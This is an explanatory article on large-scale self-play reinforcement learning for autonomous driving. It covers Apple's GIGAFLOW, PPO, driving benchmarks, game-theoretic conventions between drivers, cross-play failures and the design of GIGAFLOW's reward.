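# Large-scale self-play for autonomous driving without an explicit adversary

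## Driving in simulation and reinforcement learning

In autonomous driving, self-play trains the part of the car that decides what to do next. One neural network controls every road user in a simulated town and learns from what happens to all of them, so the traffic it meets improves as it does. No driver in this traffic is rewarded for causing a crash. This differs from training against an explicit adversary, a road user that engineers have trained or searched for to make the driving policy fail. The best-known self-play system for driving is Apple's GIGAFLOW. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, reported that it beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without any human driving data.

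That result leaves open whether the robustness comes from many drivers learning together or from another part of the training, such as the amount of practice. It also leaves open whether a driver trained only with copies of itself can share the road with people. The answers depend on what the training rewards, who drives the other cars in a test, and what counts as a failure in a benchmark.

### One driver at a junction

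When a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, its observation is a list of numbers giving its own speed and heading, the shape of the lane, and the position, speed and size of each nearby vehicle. The list does not include where the other drivers intend to go. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps this observation to the next action, such as pulling out, creeping forward or waiting. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and produces a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. One driver's experience over one such step is a transition, the unit used to measure the amount of practice in large training runs.

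Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use about the simplest reward one could write: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by a factor γ for every step of delay:

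return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

GIGAFLOW's training uses γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds. Suppose that at the junction, going now gets the car to its destination in 20 steps (6 seconds), while waiting for a proper gap takes 60 (18 seconds). The +1 for arriving is then discounted to 0.980 in the first case and 0.942 in the second. If waiting is perfectly safe, and a crash would come around step 10 and end the trip, going now is better only when the chance of a crash is below about 2%. This threshold follows from the reward and the discount rather than being programmed in, and it changes when they do. With no crash penalty, the acceptable risk would rise only to about 4%, because a crash also forfeits the reward for arriving.

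The policy cannot do this sum, since it does not know the probabilities. It has to find them by trying. A second network, the critic, helps by estimating the value of each situation, which is the return that the driver can expect from there on. Comparing the value before and after an action gives the advantage, a measure of how much better the action turned out than the critic expected:

advantage = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the current one)

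Say the critic puts the waiting car at 0.90. The car creeps forward, the view clears, and the new situation is worth 0.94. The advantage is 0.999 × 0.94 − 0.90, or about +0.04. Had the car pulled out in front of the van and landed in a situation worth 0.30, the advantage would have been −0.60. (In practice the estimate also blends in the following steps, with shrinking weights.)

GIGAFLOW and Cornelisse and colleagues' drivers both train with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. The policy assigns a probability to every action, and PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, while limiting how far one batch of experience can push. Write A for the advantage, ρ for the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one, and ε for a small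 number, usually 0.2. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the policy waited with probability 0.50 and waiting turned out well, there is nothing more to gain once that probability reaches 0.60. The minimum is there for the opposite case: when an update has made a good action less likely, the whole loss still counts and pushes the probability back up. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

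### Why copying human drivers is not enough

Imitation learning does not use a reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers train a network on recordings of human driving to assign high probability to whatever the human did next. The network predicts human driving well, but problems arise when its own output steers the car.

Nearly every observation in the recordings comes from a car driven by a competent person. If the network makes a small error and ends up 20 centimetres off its line, pointing slightly the wrong way, few recordings cover that situation. Its next action is then a little worse and leaves the car in a situation even less like the recordings. This is usually called covariate shift. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) shows a case in which a network trained on human paths begins to extrapolate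 its own errors half a second into the simulation and eventually leaves the road.

Scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, show how large the gap is. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the plan has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner moves the car. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) compares an imitation planner with a simple rule that follows the lane and keeps its distance. The imitation planner scored higher in the open-loop test, 0.90 to 0.30, but lower in the closed-loop test with traffic that reacts, 0.67 to 0.76. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the rule may have had an unfair advantage there, because the surrounding cars ran a similar rule. But the rule also scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68, when the other cars only replayed their recordings.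 Scores also depend on which cities the training data covers. The same type of planner, trained on Las Vegas alone, scored 0.57 there and 0.18 in Singapore, where cars drive on the left.

Under reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training situations, so a policy that tends to drift gets many examples of drifting and learns to correct it. However, someone has to write a reward and build a simulator with believable traffic, and the method does not automatically outperform behaviour cloning. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) tested both approaches in the same simulator. The best behaviour-cloning policy collided in 4.6% of tests, against 4.9% and 6.5% for two reinforcement-learning policies. This ranking means little, because the baselines were deliberately simple and the reinforcement learning used an older algorithm than PPO. The gap between the two reinforcement-learning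 policies is more interesting, since they differed only in the traffic they had trained among.

### Object-level simulation and its traffic

The simulators in most of this work operate at the level of objects. Each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian is a box with a position, heading, speed and size. Road edges are rows of points, and traffic lights are colours. The policy receives these data directly instead of camera images, which makes simulation much faster. *GPUDRIVE* (Kazemkhani et al., 2024) describes a simulator that runs more than a million steps per second on a single graphics processor. However, this approach leaves out most of the difficulty of perception. nuPlan's boxes, for instance, come from labelling software that uses both earlier and later sensor frames, whereas a car on the road has no access to later frames.

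A simulator also has to control the other road users. The simplest option is log replay, in which each of them repeats its recorded path. Their movements come from real human behavior, but they don't respond to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind drives into it. Other cars make room for a merge only if they did so in the recording. Dauner and colleagues call the resulting traffic excessively aggressive.

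The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and its gap s to the car ahead:

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

Here a is the strongest acceleration allowed, v₀ the target speed, s* a safety margin, and δ an exponent, usually 4. With a = 1 m/s² and a target speed of 15 m/s, a car doing 10 m/s accelerates at about 0.55 m/s² when the gap is twice the safety margin. It slows at about 0.2 m/s² when the gap equals the margin, and brakes at about 3.2 m/s² when the gap is half the margin. An IDM car therefore responds to the tested car only by changing its speed along its own path. It does not swerve or change lanes, and it gives way to anything that gets in front of it. Dauner and colleagues find this traffic unrealistically passive. In nuPlan the formula covers only vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists are always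 replayed from recordings.

That passivity can harm policies trained with it. Fu and colleagues trained one policy among IDM cars and another among replayed cars, then tested each in both kinds of traffic. The IDM-trained policy collided in 6.5% of tests among IDM cars and 25.2% among replayed cars, while the replay-trained policy collided in 4.9% and 8.7%, respectively. They suggest that because IDM cars stop for the learner, it has little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself. The experiment was small and used one algorithm, but a fourfold increase is hard to attribute to noise. Interpreting a collision rate therefore requires knowing how the other cars were controlled in both training and testing.

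The remaining option is to control the other cars with learned drivers, which are networks that can respond to the tested car by yielding, overtaking, swerving or not giving way. They are only as realistic as their training makes them. Kazemkhani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train drivers that reached 95% of their goals and were not confined to recorded paths, but described them as "extremely aggressive".

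### The benchmarks

CARLA is an open simulator with fictional towns. Each test is a route of one to three kilometres that takes several minutes. The traffic consists of reactive, rule-based cars that can change lanes, and scripted events, such as a pedestrian darting into the road, are based on a US catalogue of pre-crash situations. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the one for hitting another vehicle. CARLA can render camera images, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave their policy exact positions, as they did everywhere else.

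nuPlan draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its tests last 15 seconds, with either replayed or IDM vehicles. The public version that most papers report is Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios of 14 types that Dauner and colleagues assembled. Scoring has two layers. The first is a weighted average of safe time-to-collision (weight 5), progress (5), respect for the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The second multiplies that average by factors for at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making any progress at all. A car that does everything right except drive smoothly thus gets 14/16, or 0.875, while one that causes a crash with another vehicle gets zero however well it drove otherwise. Red lights do not enter the score.

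The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds more than 100,000 recorded street scenes of nine seconds each, with the map, the traffic lights and the path of every road user. Waymax is Waymo's simulator for these scenes. It uses the first second to set the scene and simulates the other eight in 80 steps, with replayed traffic or with IDM cars that keep to their recorded paths and adjust only their speed. It reports its metrics separately and does not combine them into one score. (Waymo also runs a challenge on the same data that scores how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic.)

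Most of the results in this field come down to five measures.

| Metric | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of tests in which the tested car's box overlaps another road user's at any moment | Contact in 65 of 1,000 tests gives 6.5% |
| At-fault collision rate | Share of tests with a collision that a stated rule attributes to the tested car | Driving into the back of a queue counts; a replayed car hitting the tested car from behind does not |
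| Off-road rate | Share of tests in which the car leaves the drivable surface | Cutting a corner across the kerb |
| Route progress | Distance covered along the route, divided by the distance the recorded human covered | 100 m against the human's 80 m gives 125% |
| Average displacement error | Mean distance between the car and where the recorded human was at the same moment | Following the human's exact path 5 m behind gives 5 m |

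None of these metrics is a fully reliable measure of good driving. Waymax counts every contact as a collision, whoever caused it. Progress above 100% may mean confident driving or just haste. Fu and colleagues' IDM-trained policy, whose reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and leaving the road, covered 178% of the human distance. Displacement error penalizes a car for choosing a different lane from the human driver, even when both lanes are equally good. When Fu and colleagues had the simulated car repeat the human driver's own path, it still registered a collision in 0.61% of tests and left the road in 0.32%, because the boxes and the map contain errors. When collision and off-road rates are near zero, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point may therefore have little to do with driving.

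## Training against copies of oneself instead of an adversary

Adversarial training and self-play differ in what the other cars are rewarded for. That reward determines the traffic the policy practises in and what anyone can guarantee about the policy around drivers that were not part of its training.

### Driving as a game

In the previous section's junction example, one car was learning and the traffic was part of its surroundings. If every car is learning, the situation is a partially observed stochastic game. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, define such a game by a set of players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and everyone's actions. Each player also has its own reward function and observation function. In driving, the state includes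 the position, speed and destination of every road user, and all of them act at once.

A driver's expected return therefore depends on what everyone else does. Write J_i(π_i, π_−i) for the expected return of driver i when it follows policy π_i and the others follow π_−i. Its policy is a best response if no other policy would earn it more against those same drivers. When every driver's policy is a best response to the rest, the policies form a Nash equilibrium:

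J_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ J_i(π′_i, π_−i) for every driver i and every alternative policy π′_i

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), in which one shared policy drives up to 64 cars in a scene, points out that most of the famous successes of self-play came in variants of zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Driving is general-sum because two drivers both lose if they crash and both save time if they quickly settle who goes first.

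### The two objectives

Adversarial training makes driving zero-sum by construction. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) writes the objective as

max over θ, min over ψ, of J(π_θ, ψ)

where θ stands for the weights of the driving policy, ψ for the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and J for the tested driver's expected return. The traffic may do anything physically plausible that lowers J. Its own trips do not count, so a car that rams the driver loses nothing by it.

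In self-play, each driver i solves a different problem:

max over π_i of J_i(π_i, π_−i), with π_−i fixed at the current policies

After each update, the improved policy also controls the other cars, so training continues among better drivers. A self-play driver may still force another car to brake if that saves time, but it has no reason to cause a crash, because it would be penalized too.

The attraction of an adversary is that it goes looking for rare dangers. Aggressive cut-ins hardly ever occur in driving logs, and nothing in the self-play objective makes them more frequent. The adversary in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* starts from a model of ordinary traffic and reweights it:

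new probability of a manoeuvre ∝ ordinary probability × exp(−J/τ)

Suppose the car ahead normally keeps its lane, giving the driver a return of 1, but cuts in 1% of the time, giving a return of −1. With the temperature τ at 0.5, the adversary makes the car cut in about 36% of the time. A lower τ concentrates the traffic on the worst case, while a higher τ keeps it closer to normal. Because J is the driver's whole return, the adversary also earns reward for pushing the driver off the road or holding it up. Many earlier adversaries looked only for collisions, so a driver could learn to avoid those while staying weak elsewhere.

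An adversary can also be too strong. If every attempt to move ends in a crash, the policy can learn only to stand still. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a policy trained against an unconstrained attacker gets no useful learning signal and collapses into overly conservative driving.

### An automatic curriculum

In self-play, the difficulty comes from the other learners. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Go. A single player who wants to surround as much of a 19 × 19 board as possible should place stones along the edge. Once the player discovers this, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who also places stones creates a game that has occupied people for millennia. The paper uses the term autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that learners generate by adapting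 to one another.

Training in traffic should pass through similar stages without an engineer having to specify them. At first the cars steer more or less at random, and the useful skill is avoiding each other. Once most cars hold their lanes, more of the remaining problems occur at junctions and merges. When most also give way sensibly, a driver can gain time by judging which gaps others will leave.

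Self-play can still need manual adjustment. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's small traffic game, the cars got stuck and never moved, because moving meant crashing into other cars that had not yet learned to drive. Raising the collision penalty gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 episodes fixed this.

People often describe self-play drivers as co-evolving, even though one network controls them all. A car on the main road and a car in a side street run the same weights on different observations, so they behave as different players. If an update makes side-street cars drive more aggressively, main-road cars face new conditions, and the next update to the same weights adapts to them. Sharing weights does not make the cars altruistic, because PPO scores each action by the return of the driver that took it and treats the other cars as part of the environment.

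Such a curriculum can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that adapts to its own latest version may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better. A policy can also forget how to handle an opponent that no longer appears in training. Leibo and colleagues report that successful systems therefore usually practise against a large and varied set of older versions as well. Driving systems add variety in other ways. GIGAFLOW randomises its drivers' reward weights, while *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds rule-based road users such as jaywalking pedestrians and uses a population of policies to break the symmetry between copies.

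It is unclear how much this kind of variety can achieve. *CounterPlay* (2026) starts from a driver that had trained with varied rewards for 100 billion transitions and still had persistent problems with yielding and running out of time. It attributes these problems to the driver having only ever met copies of its own policy, however varied their styles. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) proposes a method between self-play and training against an adversary. Some cars act as probes, and their reward depends on how much they change the driving policy's uncertainty, not on crashes themselves. They therefore steer toward situations the policy has not yet learned to handle. Of the methods the paper compares that run one network in several modes, only this one beat plain self-play.

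### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play that reaches an equilibrium provides a worst-case guarantee. Suppose player 1's expected payoff at the equilibrium is v, so player 2's is −v. By the definition of equilibrium, player 2 cannot get more than −v by switching strategies. Because the payoffs sum to zero, player 1 gets at least v whatever player 2 does. Player 1's strategy is therefore a maximin strategy, one whose worst-case expected payoff is as high as possible, even though player 1 practised only against itself. The guarantee also holds against an opponent that learned a different equilibrium.

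The guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium, and a very strong policy may be far from one. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy using only self-play. It beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. They then trained a second agent solely to beat the first, and it won about 90% of the time.

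In a general-sum game, the argument fails because player 2's loss need not be player 1's gain. Equilibrium still means that the other driver cannot help itself by switching strategies, but it may well switch to one that hurts both drivers, for instance because it learned to drive elsewhere. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows that a third player can break the guarantee even when all payoffs sum to a constant. In the paper's example, two players attack each other while a third relaxes. This is an equilibrium, but the third player loses heavily if the other two attack it together.

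Self-play strategies provably hold up against new opponents if the game is close to a collection of two-player constant-sum games and the strategies are near equilibrium in each one. This may explain why self-play works well in six-player poker. The result is not much help in driving, which is not constant-sum because a crash harms both parties.

### Two cars at a one-lane gap

Two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, and only one can pass at a time. Each driver chooses to go or to yield. The table gives a driver's own payoff.

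| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −10 | 1 |
| Yield | 0 | −1 |

A car does better to yield if the other goes (a payoff of 0 rather than −10) and to go if the other yields (1 rather than −1). There are therefore two equilibria without randomness, one where the right car goes and the left one yields, and one where they do the reverse.

In another equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the other car goes with probability q, going earns −10q + (1 − q) = 1 − 11q on average, and yielding earns −(1 − q) = q − 1. A driver is willing to randomise only when the two are equal, which happens at q = 1/6. Each driver then earns −5/6 on average. The cars crash in 1 meeting out of 36, and both wait in 25 out of 36.

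Self-play can reach any of these outcomes, depending on what the drivers observe. If the other car goes with probability q, going slightly more often changes a driver's return in proportion to 2 − 12q, so it helps when q is below 1/6 and hurts when q is above 1/6. If the cars cannot tell which side they are on, the shared network has to give both the same probability of going, and training pushes it toward 1/6. If they can tell, this balance is unstable. When the cars on the right happen to go slightly more often than 1/6 of the time, the cars on the left do better by going less, which makes going more attractive on the right, until the right car always goes. If the cars on the left had happened to go more often at first, the population would have learned the opposite rule.

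A rule like this is a convention for deciding who goes, and it works only if others follow it too. When two drivers have both learned "the car on the right goes", each gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. A population that learned "the car on the left goes" does equally well. But if a driver from one population meets a driver from the other, they either both go and get −10, when each is on the side its own rule favours, or both yield and get −1, when the sides are swapped. The average is −5.5, even though each driver is using an equilibrium strategy.

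A driver that wants the best guaranteed expected payoff can ignore the conventions. If it goes with probability p, its expected payoff is −10p when the other car goes and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when the other car yields. The worse of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/12, where the driver averages −5/6 whatever the other car does.

| Driver | Average among copies of itself | Average with a "left goes" driver | Worst case |
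|---|---|---|---|
| "Right goes" | 0.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Goes with probability 1/6 | −0.83 | −1.17 | −1.67 |
| Maximin, goes with probability 1/12 | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |

MacQueen and Wright define vulnerability as the drop from a strategy's payoff in training to its worst payoff against some set of new players. It is 6 for the "right goes" driver and 0 for the maximin driver. But the maximin driver's payoff is 1.33 lower per meeting than that of drivers in a population with a convention, and when two maximin drivers meet, both wait 84% of the time. These results assume that the other car cannot see the driver's choice before making its own. Against an adversary that reacts, going always brings −10 and yielding always −1, so the best policy is never to go. This is a simple example of the overly conservative driving that adversarial training can produce.

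Conventions can also depend on a signal that is missing later. If a light at the gap picks one car at random to go, each driver averages 0.5. Without the light, each driver knows only that it used to go half the time. If both now go half the time independently, each averages −2.5. MacQueen and Wright warn that copies in self-play can coordinate this way through their shared history of play, without any visible light.

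### Conventions that did not match

The experiment closest to driving is the traffic game from Lerer and Peysakhovich. Ten cars moved around a grid with only a local view, earning +1 for each destination reached and −5 for hitting another car. Across 20 separate training runs, the cars learned to keep left in some runs and right in others. A car trained under one convention earned less when it joined nine cars that followed the other. Training with twenty recorded actions, two from each car in the existing group, was enough to steer a new car to that group's convention, though twenty actions were far too few to learn to drive by copying them.

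Their other experiments show that self-play can also settle on a worse equilibrium. In a hunting game, two players could each collect plants worth 1 or together catch a stag worth 5 to each of them. Players trained together never learned to hunt, because going for the stag is useless while the partner is still bad at it. On the road, the equivalent might be a population of drivers who all wait too long at junctions.

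*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured the mismatch in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. A perfect score is 25. Agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

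Their remedy, other-play, trains each agent with a partner whose view of the game is randomly relabelled:

max over π of the average, over relabellings φ, of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is any relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the card colours. An agent can no longer benefit from a private code based on particular colours. Adding other-play to the same method raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the score with training partners. In a test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The sample is small, but the other-play agent did better in 15 of the 20 paired games and worse in 3.

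Other-play needs something in the game that sets one solution apart. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two strangers choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the last pays 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns 0.11 on average with a stranger, while other-play picks the last lever and earns 0.9. The one-lane gap has no solution that stands out in this way. If relabelling swaps left and right, it rules out both conventions, and two drivers maximising their joint payoff do best by each going with probability 1/8, for an average of −0.81. It would help if one car usually arrived first, since "first to arrive goes" wastes less time than the opposite rule. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that when several incompatible solutions are equally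 good under the other-play objective, separate runs can still choose different ones.

Full Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for territory but need temporary allies to make progress. In the no-press version they cannot talk, and an attack often succeeds only if one player's supporting order exactly matches another's move. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent for this version without human data and put one copy among six SearchBots, agents built on human games. It scored 11.0%, below the equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot among six of the self-play agents scored 1.1%. Agents from two self-play runs that differed only in their random seed also did poorly when placed among each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. An agent that began from human games and then improved by self-play scored 36.3% among the SearchBots, so the starting point strongly affected which equilibrium it reached.

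More training would not necessarily close this gap. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even with infinite computing power, self-play does not guarantee good performance with human partners, because there may be many workable conventions and people use only a few of them.

Driving conventions are probably less arbitrary than those in Hanabi or Diplomacy. Drivers have to brake for a queue under any convention, and lane markings settle many questions that a bare grid leaves open. But Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that self-play drivers have no reason to prefer one side of the road. They add that drivers used to how their own copies react may pass much closer to each other than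 people would find comfortable. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse.

### Robust against whom

Calling a driving policy robust requires saying which other drivers it can cope with. Vulnerability is a worst case over a chosen set of players, so it makes this explicit. Research on self-play driving uses five such sets, ordered here roughly from the weakest robustness claim to the strongest.

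Robustness with one's own population is the weakest kind of robustness. A low collision rate among copies shows that training worked and that the drivers have settled on compatible behaviour. The "right goes" driver passes this test with 0.5.

Rule-based traffic, such as IDM cars, is at least unfamiliar to a policy trained against its own copies. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a policy with almost no at-fault collisions among its copies had roughly ten times as many among IDM cars. But a test against cars that give way can hide a mismatch. At the gap, the "right goes" driver averages 0 against a car that always yields. It never crashes, and the only sign of the mismatch is that both cars wait whenever it is on the left.

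Replaying recordings of human drivers tests a policy against real driving conventions. In street scenes not used in training, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's pure self-play policy collided with copies of itself in 8.9% of cases and with replayed human drivers in 27.3%. Some of that difference arises because replayed cars do not react, and a recording cannot show whether a real person would have braked or waved the car through.

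Separately trained drivers do react, but they may follow a different convention. If half of all training runs learn "right goes" and half learn "left goes", a driver that meets others at random averages −2.5 at the gap. Hu and colleagues regard cross-play as an easy first check, because a policy that fails with a policy from another run of the same training method is unlikely to succeed with people. Passing is weaker evidence, because all the runs might share a habit that no human driver has.

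Robustness to worst-case opponents is the strongest claim, and the only one that matches the minimax objective. A worst-case bound covers every driver in the other four tests if the set of permitted opponents includes them. The set needs limits, because no policy can escape a faster car trying to ram it. A policy with a good bound can still drive poorly. The maximin driver never has an expected payoff below −5/6 at the gap, but it usually waits there even when the person opposite has stopped to let it through.

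## How GIGAFLOW trains its drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues rely on varied traffic, rather than a worst-case opponent, to train GIGAFLOW's drivers. The simulator randomly varies the road users' sizes, destinations, handling and reward weights. A driver can see the positions and speeds of nearby cars, but not what kind of driver controls each one.

### The simulated roads

The roads come from eight CARLA maps with 4 to 40 km of lanes each, 136 km in total. Stretching, shearing and mirroring them produced 128 variants. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy practises both.

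Each simulated world holds between 1 and 150 road users. The simulator adds them one at a time at random positions and headings, and tries again whenever one would be off the road or overlap another road user. Some cars therefore start facing the wrong way, which gives the policy practice at recovering from bad positions.

Every road user has a final destination and up to three waypoints before it. The first of these points can be anywhere on the map. Each later one is normally 20 to 200 m from the previous one, on a lane whose direction differs by at most 60 degrees, so the route looks plausible. An episode lasts up to 1,200 steps of 0.3 seconds, or six minutes. Nobody scripts scenarios. Jams, crowded roundabouts and awkward merges arise because many cars need the same piece of road at once.

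The simulator represents road users as rectangles and the road as four-sided tiles, each a metre long. A car counts as off the road when its centre or one of its corners lies outside every tile, or when a piece of kerb lies inside its rectangle. To detect collisions, the simulator traces the paths of each car's corners from one step to the next and checks whether they cross another car. Checking only the end positions would miss some crashes, because a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 6 m in one step. The simulator records the collision but does not simulate the physics of the impact.

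Once the drivers were good, software errors caused most of the remaining failures. Many cars were counted as leaving the road when they crossed gaps between neighbouring lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched recordings of the failures, fixed the bugs, retrained the policy and then repeated the process. They report that each round improved both training and later benchmark results, so some of the final policy's robustness comes from debugging.

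### What a driver observes and does

A driver's observation has four main parts:

- **Its own vehicle:** speed, acceleration, steering angle, size, handling, and position and angle in the lane.
- **The map:** the 80 nearest points on the road's edge, about a metre apart, and up to 80 points along the surrounding lanes, 40 m apart. Each lane point comes with its distance to the next goal, much like the information from a satellite navigation system. Nearby stop lines and traffic lights are included too.
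- **Other road users:** the position, heading, velocity and size of the 20 nearest within 200 m.
- **Its own task:** the goal, the waypoints and the driver's own reward weights.

The observation leaves out other drivers' goals, accelerations, handling and reward weights. The network also has no memory, so it cannot infer from a car's past behavior that its driver is reckless. It has to act in a way that accounts for every kind of driver consistent with the current observation.

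The policy and the critic are separate networks with about 3 million parameters each, which is small by current standards. Within each, a small network turns every nearby car into a list of features, and the next stage keeps only the largest value of each feature across all cars, so the order of the cars doesn't matter and their number can change. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained with 20 visible road users and later tested with up to 40. Each network processes road points the same way. The resulting car and road features then pass through three layers of 1,024 units. During training, the system randomly hides 40% of the road-edge points and half of the lane points, which saves memory and imitates gaps in sensor data.

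Every 0.3 seconds the policy chooses one of 12 actions. Each is a combination of a forward jerk (−15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³) and a sideways jerk (−4, 0 or 4 m/s³), where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Forward motion follows two equations:

new acceleration = old acceleration + c · jerk · 0.3

new speed = old speed + ½ · (old acceleration + new acceleration) · 0.3

Here c is the vehicle's responsiveness, with 1 as the standard value. For a car with c = 1 at a steady 10 m/s, the hardest braking action takes acceleration from 0 to −4.5 m/s² in one step, close to the limit of −5, and speed drops to about 9.3 m/s. The strongest throttle action adds only 1.2 m/s². A driver can therefore brake hard almost at once but has to build up acceleration gradually. For steering, the simulator converts the sideways acceleration into a front-wheel angle and limits how far and how fast the wheels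 can turn.

### The reward

In the table below, w is a weight that the simulator draws separately for each driver, uniformly from the range shown. The table also uses v for speed in m/s, θ for the angle between the car and its lane, d for the car's sideways offset from the lane centre, and Δt for the 0.3-second time step.

| Term | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for coming within r metres of a waypoint, or of the final goal at under 3 m/s | r: 2 to 12 |
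| Collision | −(w + 0.1·v) | w: 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | w: 0 to 3 |
| Discomfort | −w for each of: forward acceleration above 3 m/s², sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², either jerk above 5 m/s³ | w: 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | w·Δt·[min(cos θ, 0) + u·min(v·cos θ, 0) + 0.0025·(1 − abs(θ)/(π/2))] | w: 0.00025 to 0.025; u: 0 to 1 |
| Lane position | −w·Δt·[abs(d − b) − 0.05·exp(0.5 − abs(d − b))], where the first part counts only if cos θ > 0.5 | w: 0.00025 to 0.0075; b: −0.5 to 0.5 |
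| Forward motion | 0.0025·Δt·max(cos θ, 0) at speeds above 2.5 m/s | fixed |
| Reversing | −w·Δt | w: 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −w | w: 0 to 1 |
| Time | −0.000025·Δt while moving or accelerating | fixed |

Drivers receive a goal reward of between 1 and 4 for completing a trip, depending on the number of waypoints. The small reward for forward motion adds up to as much as 0.9 over a six-minute episode. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that this reward sped up early learning and helped the drivers avoid gridlock. The time penalty stops when a car stands still, so drivers lose less reward by waiting at a junction.

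The collision penalty applies regardless of fault. A driver hit from behind loses reward too, so it has a reason to get out of the way when other drivers make mistakes. In one test, the trained policy briefly moved into the oncoming lane to escape a tailgater that was speeding up.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. It has no instructions for merging or overtaking, but it contains much more than the +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing that Cornelisse and colleagues use. The lane-direction term determines which side of the road to drive on, which the cars in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game had to work out among themselves. The reward also includes a rule about red lights, but it is unclear whether it includes one about stop signs. The paper's main text mentions a stop-sign penalty and its appendix does not, as Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) note in *What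 Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*.

The penalties for breaking these rules are much larger for some drivers than for others. At the top of both lane-direction ranges, driving the wrong way at 10 m/s incurs a penalty of about 0.275 per second, so four seconds of it cancel more than a whole goal reward. At the bottom of both, the penalty is 0.00025 per second, and losing the same amount would take more than an hour. Few drivers draw such low values for both, so only a few are willing to drive against the traffic.

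### One network, many styles

In reward conditioning, the simulator draws a set of reward weights for each driver at the start of an episode. It uses them to calculate that driver's reward and feeds them into the network as part of the observation. The network can then learn to take a gap under one set of weights but not under another.

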